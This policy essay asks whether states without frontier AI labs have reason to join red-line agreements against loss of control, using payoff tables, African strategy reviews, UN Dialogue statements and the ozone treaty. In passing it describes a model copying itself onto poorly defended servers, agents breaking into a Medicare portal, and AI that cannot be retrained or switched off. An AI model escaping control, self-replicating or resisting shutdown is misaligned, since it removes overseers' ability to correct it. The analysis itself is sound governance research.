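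Latecomer states have little power to secure access to useful AI alone. The *Technology and Innovation Report 2025* from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, notes that AI companies have less need to cooperate with small countries than with large markets. It also found that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance. If the same countries were absent when governments drafted a red line, others would have little reason to ask for a notice period on their behalf.

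The hardest conflict concerns open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. These offer a latecomer the best protection against a foreign kill switch, since no government can recall a copy that is already running on a ministry's own servers. UNCTAD recommends open-source AI as a way for poorer countries to share in the technology. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot also offer open models at lower prices than their American rivals, according to Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

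Open weights also make loss of control harder to prevent, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. Webster notes that people can use a downloaded model however they like, including for cyberattacks. A red line might therefore lead governments to forbid open release of the most capable models. That could hurt latecomers more than the ban on self-replication itself, although they could keep the models they had already downloaded. China might restrict open releases even without an agreement. Webster reports that President Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for both openness and control, and that the government had not decided how to balance them.

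### Sovereign AI

Many governments have responded to insecure access with plans for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country can control or at least influence. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), published by the British think tank Chatham House, recommends four strategies:

- specialise in one part of the AI supply chain
- align with one of the two AI superpowers
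- share sovereignty with other countries
- hedge by using AI from several countries

It considers some dependence on American and Chinese technology unavoidable under any of them.

Hedging is probably the easiest option. A ministry that had already tested a Chinese or an older American model could have switched to it in June and lost little. But hedging protects a state only when suppliers act separately. If the United States and China both enforced a red line, neither would supply a prohibited system, and the state would have no alternative. This would matter only if the state needed such a system.

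Building domestic capacity costs far more. Nine days before the June order, the European Commission published a package calling for about €422 billion of investment in chips, data centres, cloud services and AI over ten years. That is about €940 per person in the European Union, more than the average annual income in Malawi. The Commission has not confirmed who will pay. Nolan also reports that only about 10% of cloud contracts would have to meet a strong standard of European sovereignty.

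Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should build smaller, more efficient models. If the best American systems are only a few percentage points better, closing the gap may not be worth the price. A red line on loss of control would hardly affect this strategy, because a small model for hospital records or court translations would have none of the prohibited abilities.

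Countries could also share the cost. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wants the European Union to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Kingdom, all of them rich. UNCTAD proposes a shared facility, modelled on the European physics laboratory CERN, that could also give poorer countries access to computing power. A facility large enough to train a competitive model might exceed a computing threshold meant for frontier labs. Its members would then have good reason to want a red line based on what a model can do, with computing power used only to decide which models to test.

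## Can latecomer states change the risk at all?

A state can be fully exposed to a danger and still have good reason to ignore it. Suppose a small state's foreign ministry has five officials who work on international agreements. They could spend the year on loss of control of AI, or on fishing rights and debt relief. If nothing they do about AI changes the probability of losing control, a year spent on it does not protect the country, however terrible the loss would be. In the test for joining an agreement, q × L + G > C, this is the case where q is zero.

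Influence means how much a state's own actions change that probability, and even a small influence can matter. For a state of 20 million people, lowering the probability of human extinction by one in 100,000 would save 200 of its own citizens on average, which would justify a good deal of five officials' time.

Even without influence or an agreement, a state can prepare for a limited failure, for example by keeping paper records.

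### Which kind of public good is it?

Preventing a worldwide loss of control would be a global public good. Every state would benefit, and nobody could exclude a state that had contributed nothing. States therefore have an incentive to free-ride, enjoying the benefit without contributing. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) draw on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to ask whether the public-goods framework can help with advanced AI.

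The temptation depends on how the efforts of different states combine. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), describes three possibilities:

- **Best shot:** the most successful effort decides the result. Researchers in the United States developed polio vaccines, and the whole world could use them.
- **Weakest link:** the smallest effort decides the result. Smallpox would have survived if a single country had failed to eliminate it.
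- **Sum of efforts:** all contributions add up. With greenhouse gases, it does not matter which country makes the cuts.

The table shows these cases for State A from the earlier example, which gives up 1 unit by joining an agreement. Successful prevention lowers the risk from 10% to 6%, which is worth 4 units to State A. In the sum-of-efforts case, its own contribution accounts for 0.1 of those units. In the best-shot case, only a frontier lab's effort can succeed.

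| How efforts combine | Others act: join | Others act: stay out | Others do nothing: join | Others do nothing: stay out | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best shot | 3 | 4 | −1 | 0 | Stay out |
| Sum of efforts | 3 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0 | Stay out |
| Weakest link | 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 | Do as others do |

State A has a reason to join only if it is a weakest link and expects the others to do their part. State B, which would give up 7 units, should stay out in every case unless somebody pays it.

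Safety research is mostly a best-shot good, because if one lab found a reliable way to control superintelligence, other labs could use it too. But a single lab that didn't use it could still cause a disaster, so restraint among developers is a weakest-link good. For now, Kenya's restraint does almost nothing to reduce the risk, because no company in Kenya could build the systems that a red line would prohibit.

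Barrett's later book *Why cooperate?* has a separate chapter on mutual restraint, meaning agreements on what states ought not to do. A red line is one such agreement. It is easy for a state to promise not to build something it could not build anyway, but the promise changes very little.

Latecomers could affect the risk more as capable models spread. Suppose the United States and China each have an independent 5% chance of losing control of a dangerous system. The chance that at least one loses control is just under 10%. If 50 latecomers could later run equally dangerous systems, each with an independent 0.2% chance of losing control, the overall chance would rise to about 18%, and the latecomers together would add almost as much risk as the two frontier powers.

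Each latecomer acting alone could still remove less than 0.2 percentage points of that risk. State A would gain less than 0.2 units from this, but joining costs 1 unit. The weakest-link row of the table applies only where one state's failure would probably ruin everyone else's efforts. Meanwhile, governments may act as they do in Barrett's account of bioterrorism, where each country gets only a fraction of the benefit of preventing an attack and cannot rely on others to prevent one. Each is therefore likely to spend too little on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for example by stockpiling vaccines.

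### Data centres and data workers

Latecomers would have more influence over the risk if they could affect what frontier companies do. In *Architecture Without an Architect?*, Chesterman (2026) points out that a few companies decide what to build and when to release it, but states still have power over markets, infrastructure and important supplies. Some states have more of this power than others, which is why he objects to general talk of what "we" should do about AI.

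Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, argue that countries such as India and Singapore could matter more than researchers usually assume. One reason is that companies may train models in data centres there. A government can inspect data centres on its territory, require operators to report large training runs, and fine those that don't. When the paper appeared, Amazon and Microsoft had each announced plans for more than a gigawatt of data-centre capacity in India, about a hundred times the minimum then thought necessary to train the most capable models.

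Inspections would give India influence only if companies trained dangerous models there. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in Iowa, and a company that disliked India's rules could train its next model somewhere else. Abungu and colleagues accept that American regulation is probably the main way to restrain American labs. India's inspections would be more useful as a supplement, to stop a company from escaping American or international rules by moving a training run abroad.

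Many developers also depend on workers in poorer countries to compare their models' answers, and then train the models to produce more of the kind the workers prefer. Sama, a company with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India, labelled data for OpenAI. Abungu and colleagues suggest that governments could raise wages or taxes in this industry, which would make highly capable models more expensive to build.

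Raising the cost of labelling probably wouldn't work, because the sums are too small. Labellers in Kenya reportedly earned $13 to $16 a day. Doubling the pay of 1,000 of them would add at most $16,000 a day, about 3% of what OpenAI was spending in October 2026 to search its records for misbehaving agents. Abungu and colleagues concede that the leading companies might simply pay. Companies could also move the work to another country or use AI to judge models' answers. Higher costs might make models less safe, because developers use labellers' feedback to teach models to refuse harmful requests.

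### Chip-making inputs

Chips are a stronger source of influence than labelling, because a frontier company could replace its labellers fairly quickly but would probably need years to replace Dutch chip-making equipment or Taiwanese factories. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced*, published by the research organisation Forethought, uses this dependence as the basis of a plan for countries such as the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

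Under the plan, these countries help the United States stay ahead of China and demand continued access to frontier AI in return. They threaten to sell chips and equipment to China instead if the United States refuses. They also host data centres, invest in AI companies and use so much AI that cutting them off would be expensive. Later, they might demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States broke the agreement.

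The plan assumes that the United States needs its allies in order to win and believes they might change sides. Forethought admits that selling to China is far outside what these governments would currently consider. It also expects their leverage to shrink as the United States pulls ahead.

Even if the plan worked, it might not reduce the risk of losing control, because its main purpose is to protect middle powers from domination. Helping the United States beat China could speed up the race, and selling chips to China would help China compete. Chip suppliers could slow the race by refusing to sell to either side, but that would be a different plan with much greater drawbacks. Forethought says middle powers should demand a pause if the United States is on course for total dominance, but warns that the United States may refuse.

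If the first demand fails, Forethought's second is that superintelligence should refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. This promise would be binding only if the United States could not retrain the AI, switch it off or build a stronger one. Forethought acknowledges that this means permanently handing military and political power to AI. People could no longer correct or stop such a system, so this protection against American domination would come very close to loss of control.

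### Markets and sanctions

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* addresses the risk more directly. It proposes that middle powers form a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, rather than accept the Vassal's Wager. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders, and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider continued dangerous research, the coalition would impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

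The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its people. On rough current figures, the European Union and India together would meet both conditions. Africa has almost a fifth of the world's people but only about 3% of its output. The population condition gives populous, poor countries some bargaining power they would not have in a coalition based on wealth alone.

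The disadvantages of staying outside the coalition would increase as it grew. Eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other, which would then have good reason to follow. This assumes that the coalition acts early. The proposal includes the caveat that a superpower that believed it was close to superintelligence might accept enormous temporary losses for a chance of total victory.

The coalition might also fail to carry out its threats. As Barrett explains, a punishment has to be severe enough to change behaviour, and the countries imposing it have to be better off doing so than not. A complete embargo on the United States would be severe, but it would also badly damage the coalition's own economies. The United States could offer one member cheap AI and a tariff exemption to leave. A threat of military action against a nuclear power would be even harder to believe.

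*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes a milder use of market power. A coalition of democracies would let companies sell AI services in its markets only if they met verifiable safety standards. The proposal depends on reliable safety tests, which developers do not yet have for the most serious dangers. It also works best for products that companies want to sell. OpenAI had not released the model that broke into Australia's Medicare portal, so a rule about products on sale would not have covered it.

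### Votes in international negotiations

Poorer countries can also use their numbers in international negotiations. At the Paris climate conference in 2015, India insisted that rich countries take on stricter duties, and the final agreement said they should lead in cutting emissions. In 2001, a campaign by African and other developing countries led the World Trade Organization to confirm that governments could override drug patents to protect public health. Abungu and colleagues use these cases to argue that such countries could help shape rules on AI.

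In both cases, developing countries won more freedom for themselves. This is better evidence that they can loosen an agreement than that they can make powerful states accept restraint. The United States and China can refuse to join any AI treaty, however many countries vote for it.

Votes could therefore increase the risk as well as reduce it. Abungu and colleagues worry that governments will come to see highly capable AI as essential to their development. These governments might then support weaker international rules, and relax their own data and labour laws to attract AI companies. Relaxing its own laws would be easier for a government than stopping an American lab, because it wouldn't need anyone else's agreement.

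### A race with two players

Some models of the race to build superintelligence leave out latecomers. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the race as a choice facing the United States and China. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that both governments understand this. A race could then cause a war or a loss of control, and even the winner's political system might collapse as a few people gained enormous power. Both governments would rather neither built superintelligence, but each would race if it expected the other to.

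Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their example, one power's payoffs are as follows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

In a prisoners' dilemma, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. Here it is better only if the rival is likely to race. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, a power should hold back when

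10p > 2p + (1 − p)

which is true when p is above about 11%. The two powers could therefore cooperate without perfect inspections. Katzke and Futerman think the danger of a race might be enough to make both keep an agreement.

Latecomers could still change the game's payoffs. Suppose a coalition's sanctions reduce the payoffs for racing by half a unit, to 1.5 and 0.5. The confidence a power needs that its rival will hold back before it does the same then falls from 11% to about 6%. A power that saw an 8% chance of its rival holding back would now hold back instead of racing. A power that put the chance at 50% would hold back even without the sanctions, and one that put it at 1% would race despite them. On this model, latecomers have the most influence when the frontier powers are close to undecided.

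Others think cooperation is harder. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a prisoners' dilemma in which each side gives up safety checks to protect its lead. If racing is the better choice even against a rival that holds back, small sanctions will not stop it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that coordination is harder on AI than it was on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, though this is a qualitative judgement. Rendall and colleagues think the effects of superintelligence on international relations are very hard to predict, which is a good reason not to rely heavily on any of these models.

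### When latecomers become a source of risk

Katzke and Futerman leave latecomers out because building superintelligence currently requires enormous data centres. They acknowledge that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that better algorithms will make purely physical limits completely ineffective.

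Adapting an existing model is much cheaper than training one. Abungu and colleagues describe a technique that cut the memory needed to retrain a model with 65 billion parameters from more than 780 gigabytes to 48, which fits on a single chip. They argue that developers in India and Singapore had the skills in 2023 to turn a released frontier model into an equally capable and possibly more dangerous one. Those developers would still need a frontier company to release the weights, and many early adapted models copied the style of larger models better than their abilities.

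A state outside an agreement could become a source of risk even without skilled developers. A frontier company might move there to avoid stricter rules at home, or a model that had escaped its operators might copy itself onto poorly defended servers there. Removing the model would then resemble eradicating smallpox, because any country that could not find the copies on its servers, even one that could never build a frontier model, would leave every other country exposed.

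In *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, Adan accepts that agreement among the few leading countries may be enough for now, but expects it to fail eventually if other countries do not join. For example, one country that let people publish dangerous biological design tools could put the whole world at risk. Frontier powers would therefore eventually depend on latecomers' cooperation, which Adan argues is more likely if those governments have a say in the rules from the beginning.

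A government may also want to cooperate but be unable to. Abungu and colleagues concede that their proposals require well-resourced, efficient agencies, which most countries in the Global South have lacked. Frontier powers could help pay for such agencies out of self-interest. International assistance for the smallpox campaign totaled about $98 million, and industrial countries alone saved about $350 million a year, according to estimates Barrett cites. Even so, donors gave little voluntarily and the campaign nearly failed. A latecomer that knows it is needed could also hold out for payment, as states have done in earlier treaties.

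Frontier powers might use pressure instead. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. Members would have to prevent superintelligence from being developed on their own territory, and either help or not obstruct reasonable measures to prevent it in non-member states. MIRI's *Summary* lists sanctions and asset restrictions among these measures. If they failed, members could carry out limited cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

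The draft would also let only members own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. A state that stayed out could therefore lose access to advanced computing even if nobody there was trying to build anything dangerous. That could be reason enough to join, as with the IDAIS condition on market access.

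## What have governments without frontier labs said and done about the risk?

Most governments without a frontier lab have said little in public about losing control of AI. They talk far more about access to it, including access to models, computing power, training and money. A few have raised both subjects, and some of the richer ones have started to act on the risk. Their public positions are useful evidence of whether they see loss of control as their problem, although a government can worry about a risk without discussing it publicly.

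### What African governments have published

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) covers 35 speeches, press releases and other statements that ten African governments and the African Union issued between 2023 and 2026, along with the AI strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries and the African Union. The collection was too small and varied for software to sort reliably, so Iluobe and Selvan read every document in full and rated it by hand.

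Iluobe and Selvan rated each strategy separately for its emphasis on development and the prominence of safety. They also judged how specific its plans were and whether its tone was enthusiastic, cautious or "instrumental", meaning it treats AI as a useful tool that needs managing.

They divide safety into two parts. "Proximate" safety concerns harms from systems already in use, such as disinformation, biased algorithms and surveillance. "Structural" safety, which includes loss of control, concerns longer-term dangers such as the concentration of power in a few companies or states, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare.

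| Prominence of safety | Strategies |
|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria |
| Medium to high | Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, African Union |
| Medium | South Africa |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia |

All fourteen documents received a high rating for development. Nigeria links AI to its goal of becoming a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be Africa's AI hub.

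A government can have a high safety rating without having discussed loss of control. The strategies that deal with risk focus on disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Kenya's covers "data colonialism" and the power of online platforms, and Nigeria's has a formal system for classifying risks. Iluobe and Selvan found little discussion of the dangers of increasingly capable frontier systems in the strategies or the speeches.

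The paper sorts the speeches into three groups. Ethiopia, Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Uganda are "development champions", which promote growth and pay little attention to risk. Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda combine ambitious plans with more discussion of rules. South Africa, Kenya, Morocco and the African Union put the most emphasis on responsible use. Morocco was the most cautious. It was the only government with a high safety rating for both its strategy and its speeches, and the only one whose speeches did not receive a high rating for development.

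Ethiopia has a medium-to-high safety rating for its AI strategy but a low one for its speeches. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed has said, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

The ratings depend on the authors' judgement, and the study does not report whether a second reader would have given the same ones. It leaves out statements in which AI was a side issue and some that the authors could not translate. It also covers the governments most interested in AI. Most African states have no AI strategy, so the average government has probably paid even less attention to the risks.

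### Is AI safety a luxury good?

Iluobe and Selvan consider whether AI safety is a luxury good, something governments pay for only after they have met more basic needs. A health ministry that is short of nurses has an obvious use for its next million dollars, while the benefit of studying AI systems that might escape control is much less certain. In the economic models of acceptable risk, people similarly value safety more as they get richer.

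Iluobe and Selvan think this explanation has some merit but object that governments cannot put off these problems until their countries are richer, because many of the risks are already here. During Kenya's 2022 elections, altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions. Dependence on foreign technology is also growing and will be harder to reverse later.

This objection is persuasive for disinformation but much weaker for loss of control. African governments pay attention to harms that have already reached them but mostly leave out distant and uncertain dangers, as one would expect if the luxury-good argument is right.

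Iluobe and Selvan also object that politics and outside influence help determine whether safety and development seem to conflict. They cite research showing that large technology companies influence which issues policymakers prioritize. If companies have persuaded ministers that safety rules hinder growth, poverty is only part of the explanation. However, Iluobe and Selvan do not trace any passage in an African strategy to a company's advice.

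Income alone is a poor guide to how much these governments write about AI safety, which suggests that safety is not simply a luxury good. South Africa, the richest country in the sample, received only a medium rating for its strategy. Ethiopia and Rwanda, which are among the poorest, scored higher, and Egypt, which is much richer than either, scored low. However, thirteen countries are too few for a firm conclusion, and the ratings mostly reflect near-term harms.

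### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

In July 2026, delegations from 163 countries attended the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (developing skills, institutions and infrastructure) first. Most other groups put safety first, according to *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) from ITU, the UN agency for digital technologies.

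In their joint *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), China and the Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for finance, technology transfer and fair access to data and infrastructure. They described human oversight as essential, but asked for support so that every country could put such principles into practice.

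The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, took almost the same position. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) makes seven requests, including a global fund for AI, more open-source AI and national control over training data. It also asks for developing countries to have a substantive part in setting safety approaches, but does not mention loss of control.

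A few leaders came closer to discussing loss of control. Georgia's president spoke of preventing existential risks and aligning AI with human values, according to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the first day. Eswatini's prime minister said that AI systems should not determine their own growth outside clear human authority. He wanted enforceable national and international rules, and asked for help with computing power and research.

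In *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the United Nations' transcript of the second day, Malawi's minister said that countries like his faced an "impossible choice" between accepting unacceptable risks and being left behind. Indonesia's minister ended her speech with the principle "capacity before compliance".

| Government or group | On human control of AI | On access |
|---|---|---|
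| Eswatini | AI must not determine its own growth outside human authority | Computing power, research capacity |
| Georgia | Prevent existential risks; align AI with human values | No specific request |
| Thailand | Asked whether countries can adopt AI "while remaining in control" | No specific request |
| Pakistan | Humans keep oversight and final legal responsibility | Shared computing, open-source models, a global fund |
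| India | Preserve human oversight | Close the gaps in capacity |
| Indonesia | Keep meaningful human oversight | Computing power, finance, AI in local languages |
| G77 and China | Human oversight is essential | Finance, technology transfer, infrastructure |
| Malawi | Did not say which risks were unacceptable | Energy, computing power, skills |
| South Centre | Nothing specific | A global fund, technology transfer, open-source AI |

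Only the speakers in the table from Eswatini and Georgia clearly described something like loss of control, and only Eswatini's also asked for access. "Human oversight" is a much broader idea, and often means that a person checks an AI system's decision about a loan or a medical scan. A government can require such checks without considering a model that resists shutdown.

The setting also encouraged speakers to focus on access. Ministers had three minutes each in a session on sharing AI's benefits, and safety had a separate session. The meeting opened five days after Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide, so governments had just seen how easily they could lose access to a model. They did not yet know about the break-ins at Hugging Face and Australia's Medicare portal. The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, will better show whether those break-ins changed their priorities.

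After the Geneva meeting, its co-chairs identified four areas of growing agreement, which did not include loss of control. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them as AI's promise for development, the divides between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation.

### What governments have done

India's AI governance guidelines, published in November 2025, list loss of control among the risks of AI, but one of their principles puts responsible innovation ahead of cautious restraint. In Geneva, India's minister said the guidelines sought inclusive growth "without stifling innovation". He said that the AI Impact Summit, hosted by India in New Delhi in February 2026, had endorsed human oversight and the prevention of misuse. He also said that countries in the Global South could not take part meaningfully in AI governance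 until they had closed their gaps in capacity.

Governments without frontier labs have also helped put AI on the international agenda. In September 2025, South Korea chaired a UN Security Council debate on AI. Turkey's deputy foreign minister called it the Council's first high-level open debate on the subject, according to a UN transcript. Bahrain is leading exploratory work towards a study of a global treaty on AI risks, though this is still a long way from a draft treaty.

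Richer governments without frontier labs have done more at home. Singapore has brought safety researchers together to agree on research priorities, and Germany plans a national institute to evaluate advanced AI systems. The European Union's code of practice for developers covers loss of control, and Australia is considering a safety regulator after the Medicare breach. By contrast, Iluobe and Selvan report that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes.

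This contrast fits the luxury-good argument better than the African strategies do. Running an institute takes far more money and specialists than writing a paragraph about safety. But a shortage of specialists could explain the difference even if poorer governments considered the danger just as serious as richer ones do.

Costa Rica's minister proposed that countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reporting before the 2027 Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*. A state could take these useful steps without building its own laboratory, which would cost much more.

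### What experts think

*Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a 2026 Geneva Graduate Institute study by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues, surveyed 17 experts, including diplomats, officials, company staff and academics. Latin America was the main case and African Union members were a comparison, but the researchers had difficulty recruiting African experts.

About 82% of the experts rated their concern about catastrophic AI risks at six or more out of ten. When asked how severe seven types of risk would be, they ranked military use highest and "loss of control or malfunctioning" lowest, though 59% still rated the severity of the latter as high or very high. That category is hard to interpret because it combines a lasting loss of control with ordinary malfunctions, which can be much less serious.

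In interviews, some experts used "lack of control" to mean that the public and its governments had little say over the companies developing AI. A minister who asks for more control over AI may also mean more say over these companies. Better shutdown mechanisms would not satisfy that request if a foreign company still decided when to use them.

The Latin American respondents expected little regional cooperation. About 78% considered the lack of a regional framework a constraint, and 56% rated the likelihood of meaningful agreement on standards within two to three years as two out of five. These percentages match seven and five people out of nine, a sample too small to show much about expert opinion across the region.

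The wider group of experts thought countries could most easily cooperate on capacity-building, incident reporting and shared categories of risk. They rated sharing computing power and details of advanced models as least feasible. If the experts are right, governments are more likely to get the training they asked for in Geneva than the computing power.

### Southern campaigners and red lines

Many civil-society groups in the Global South support red lines, but usually not the ones proposed to prevent loss of control. The Global South Alliance, a coalition of such groups, wants governments to agree on how to define red lines and to discuss moratoria on AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. Most of its red lines concern what people do with AI. They would cover applications incompatible with human rights, democracy and the wellbeing of society, according to CADE's *Global South Alliance calls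 for rights-based and inclusive UN AI governance process*.

The Alliance also objects to "ethics dumping", in which companies deploy experimental AI in countries without safeguards. Rules against this could reduce the risk from unreliable AI agents as well as from abuse of AI. Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* reports that participants at a related consultation said affected communities should help decide where to draw the red lines.

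IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, wants a different emphasis. In *AI Governance from the South*, Shobhit S. and Sanjay (2026) summarise a meeting that the non-profit helped to organise alongside the New Delhi summit. They argue that the growing focus on "AI safety" limits governance to technical and "often speculative" risks and neglects existing inequality. They propose "baselines", or minimum conditions in areas such as labour, the environment and public accountability, and would treat breaking any of them as crossing a red line.

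One of their red lines would forbid market structures that keep AI capabilities in the hands of a few companies. This addresses much more directly than a ban on self-replicating AI the complaint that AI rules entrench the leaders. But another of their baselines, fair access to computing power, could enable more developers to build dangerous systems. An agreement that included both aims would have to widen access while restricting the most dangerous work.

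The two approaches overlap in practice. The Future Society, which also works on red lines for loss of control, helped to organise the New Delhi meeting. In July, the Global Digital Justice Forum, whose members include IT for Change, and the Global South Alliance said in a joint statement that AI development has strengthened "neocolonial structures of development", according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026). They want "a South-led AI paradigm", according to Lean's *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (2026).

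### Public opinion

Large international surveys have measured trust in AI and concern about it, which are only loosely related to fear of losing control. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries how the increased use of AI in daily life made them feel. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, 16% were more excited than concerned, and 42% felt both equally. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited, compared with 16% of South Koreans, so people in countries without frontier labs are not necessarily more worried. Only 12% of Kenyans had heard or read a lot about AI.

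The University of Melbourne and KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). About 57% of respondents in emerging economies were willing to trust AI systems, compared with 39% in advanced economies. This greater trust might help explain why governments in poorer countries promote AI so enthusiastically, but their promotion might also have increased the trust. Online surveys like this one miss people without internet access, who make up most of the population in low-income countries.

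Someone can trust a translation app and still fear superintelligence. A better survey would ask people in rich and poor countries the same questions about AI systems their developers could not stop. It would also ask how much access to useful AI they would give up to reduce that risk.

### Why do latecomers talk more about access?

At least five explanations fit what governments have said, and more than one may be true of the same government. Each explanation would leave different evidence.

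| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Officials have considered the danger and decided that other needs matter more | Internal papers that assess the risk and give reasons for the decision |
| Officials lack expertise | Positions that change after independent technical advice |
| Officials think they cannot affect the outcome | More attention to the danger in states that gain influence over AI developers |
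| Companies have changed their priorities | Draft policies that lose safety provisions after companies comment on them |
| They are bargaining | Objections to red lines that disappear once they receive funds or secure access |

Public documents cannot show whether officials considered loss of control and decided to leave it out. Malawi's minister recognised a trade-off between risk and development but did not say how his government would resolve it.

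The evidence for a lack of expertise is better. Costa Rica's minister said that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, and some may have nobody whose job is to study frontier models. But the delegates in Geneva heard at least one warning just before the government speeches began, when the closing speaker from the UN's scientific panel said that most people underestimate how much more intelligent AI could become. Ministers had probably written their speeches by then, so their positions in 2027 will be a fairer test.

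A government that takes the danger seriously may still say little about it because it has little influence over AI developers. Iluobe and Selvan point out that near-term harms have identifiable victims and fit existing laws. Zambia's parliament can pass a law on deepfakes but has little power over a training run in California. Eswatini has no more influence over American developers than Zambia does, yet its prime minister spoke clearly about human authority. Speeches take little effort, so budgets and staff would be better evidence of a government's priorities.

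Governments may also underestimate their influence. FES's *global dialogue on ai governance* describes a panel that highlighted how countries on the "demand side" could use their purchasing and markets to secure safeguards.

Companies had opportunities to influence governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the Geneva meeting that 27% of working-age people in the Global North used AI, compared with 15% in the Global South, and called for more infrastructure and training. But developing countries have their own reasons to want infrastructure and training. Organisations worried about catastrophic risks also try to influence policy, so a study of lobbying should record their meetings with officials too.

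Indonesia's "capacity before compliance" sounds most like bargaining. However, G77 and China's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) shows that the group was already discussing how to use AI for sustainable development in September 2025, the month the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* appeared, so its interest in development did not begin as a reply to that campaign. Its members could still make funding a condition of accepting red lines. A government that was only bargaining should enforce the rules willingly once it had the money, while one that considered the danger remote might sign for the money and then neglect enforcement.

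Researchers could also use the incidents of 2026 as a test, by comparing governments whose agencies received a notice from OpenAI about its agents with similar governments whose agencies did not. A notice shows officials that the danger is real but gives them no new power over OpenAI. If governments that received one started spending more on prevention, low influence could not have been the only reason for their earlier silence.

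## Did shared danger bring latecomer states into earlier agreements?

Shared danger alone has seldom brought latecomer states into an agreement. Governments have negotiated over other dangers that cross borders, including damage to the ozone layer, pandemic influenza and nuclear war. In all three cases, states that lacked an important technology, or were only beginning to acquire it, had to decide whether to accept rules shaped mostly by richer or better-armed countries. The latecomers usually cooperated when they got something in return or had little to give up.

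### The ozone layer

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation, which can cause skin cancer and cataracts. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the layer. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut their use of CFCs.

Ozone loss endangered every country, but not equally. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, says skin cancers are especially common in pale-skinned populations. It expects full compliance to lower ultraviolet radiation by 2–6% at mid-latitudes by 2090, but to change it by less than 3% in the tropics. Australians therefore had more to fear from skin cancer than Indians did, although cataracts and crop damage were a concern for both. Sunstein (2007) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States had enough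 to lose to make cutting CFCs worthwhile even if no other country did.

The treaty gave developing countries that used little of these chemicals an extra ten years to comply. China and India qualified but refused to join. *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010) quotes a spokesman for China's environment agency who said that if the ozone layer broke down, "we'll suffer the most". But the spokesman also said the call for modernisation was "so irresistible" that China would go on making the chemicals.

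Both governments thought rich countries should pay. Those countries had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88% of the CFCs. India also worried that it would have to buy substitutes from foreign companies that owned the technology. Two-thirds of its CFC users were small or informal businesses, and officials did not know how to find them all.

China and India had a strong bargaining position because the rich countries could not protect the ozone layer without them. They used only a small share of the world's CFCs in the late 1980s, but China had twelve factories making them and India had four. If China, India, Indonesia and Brazil had joined and used their full grace period, their growing consumption could still have doubled the 1986 total.

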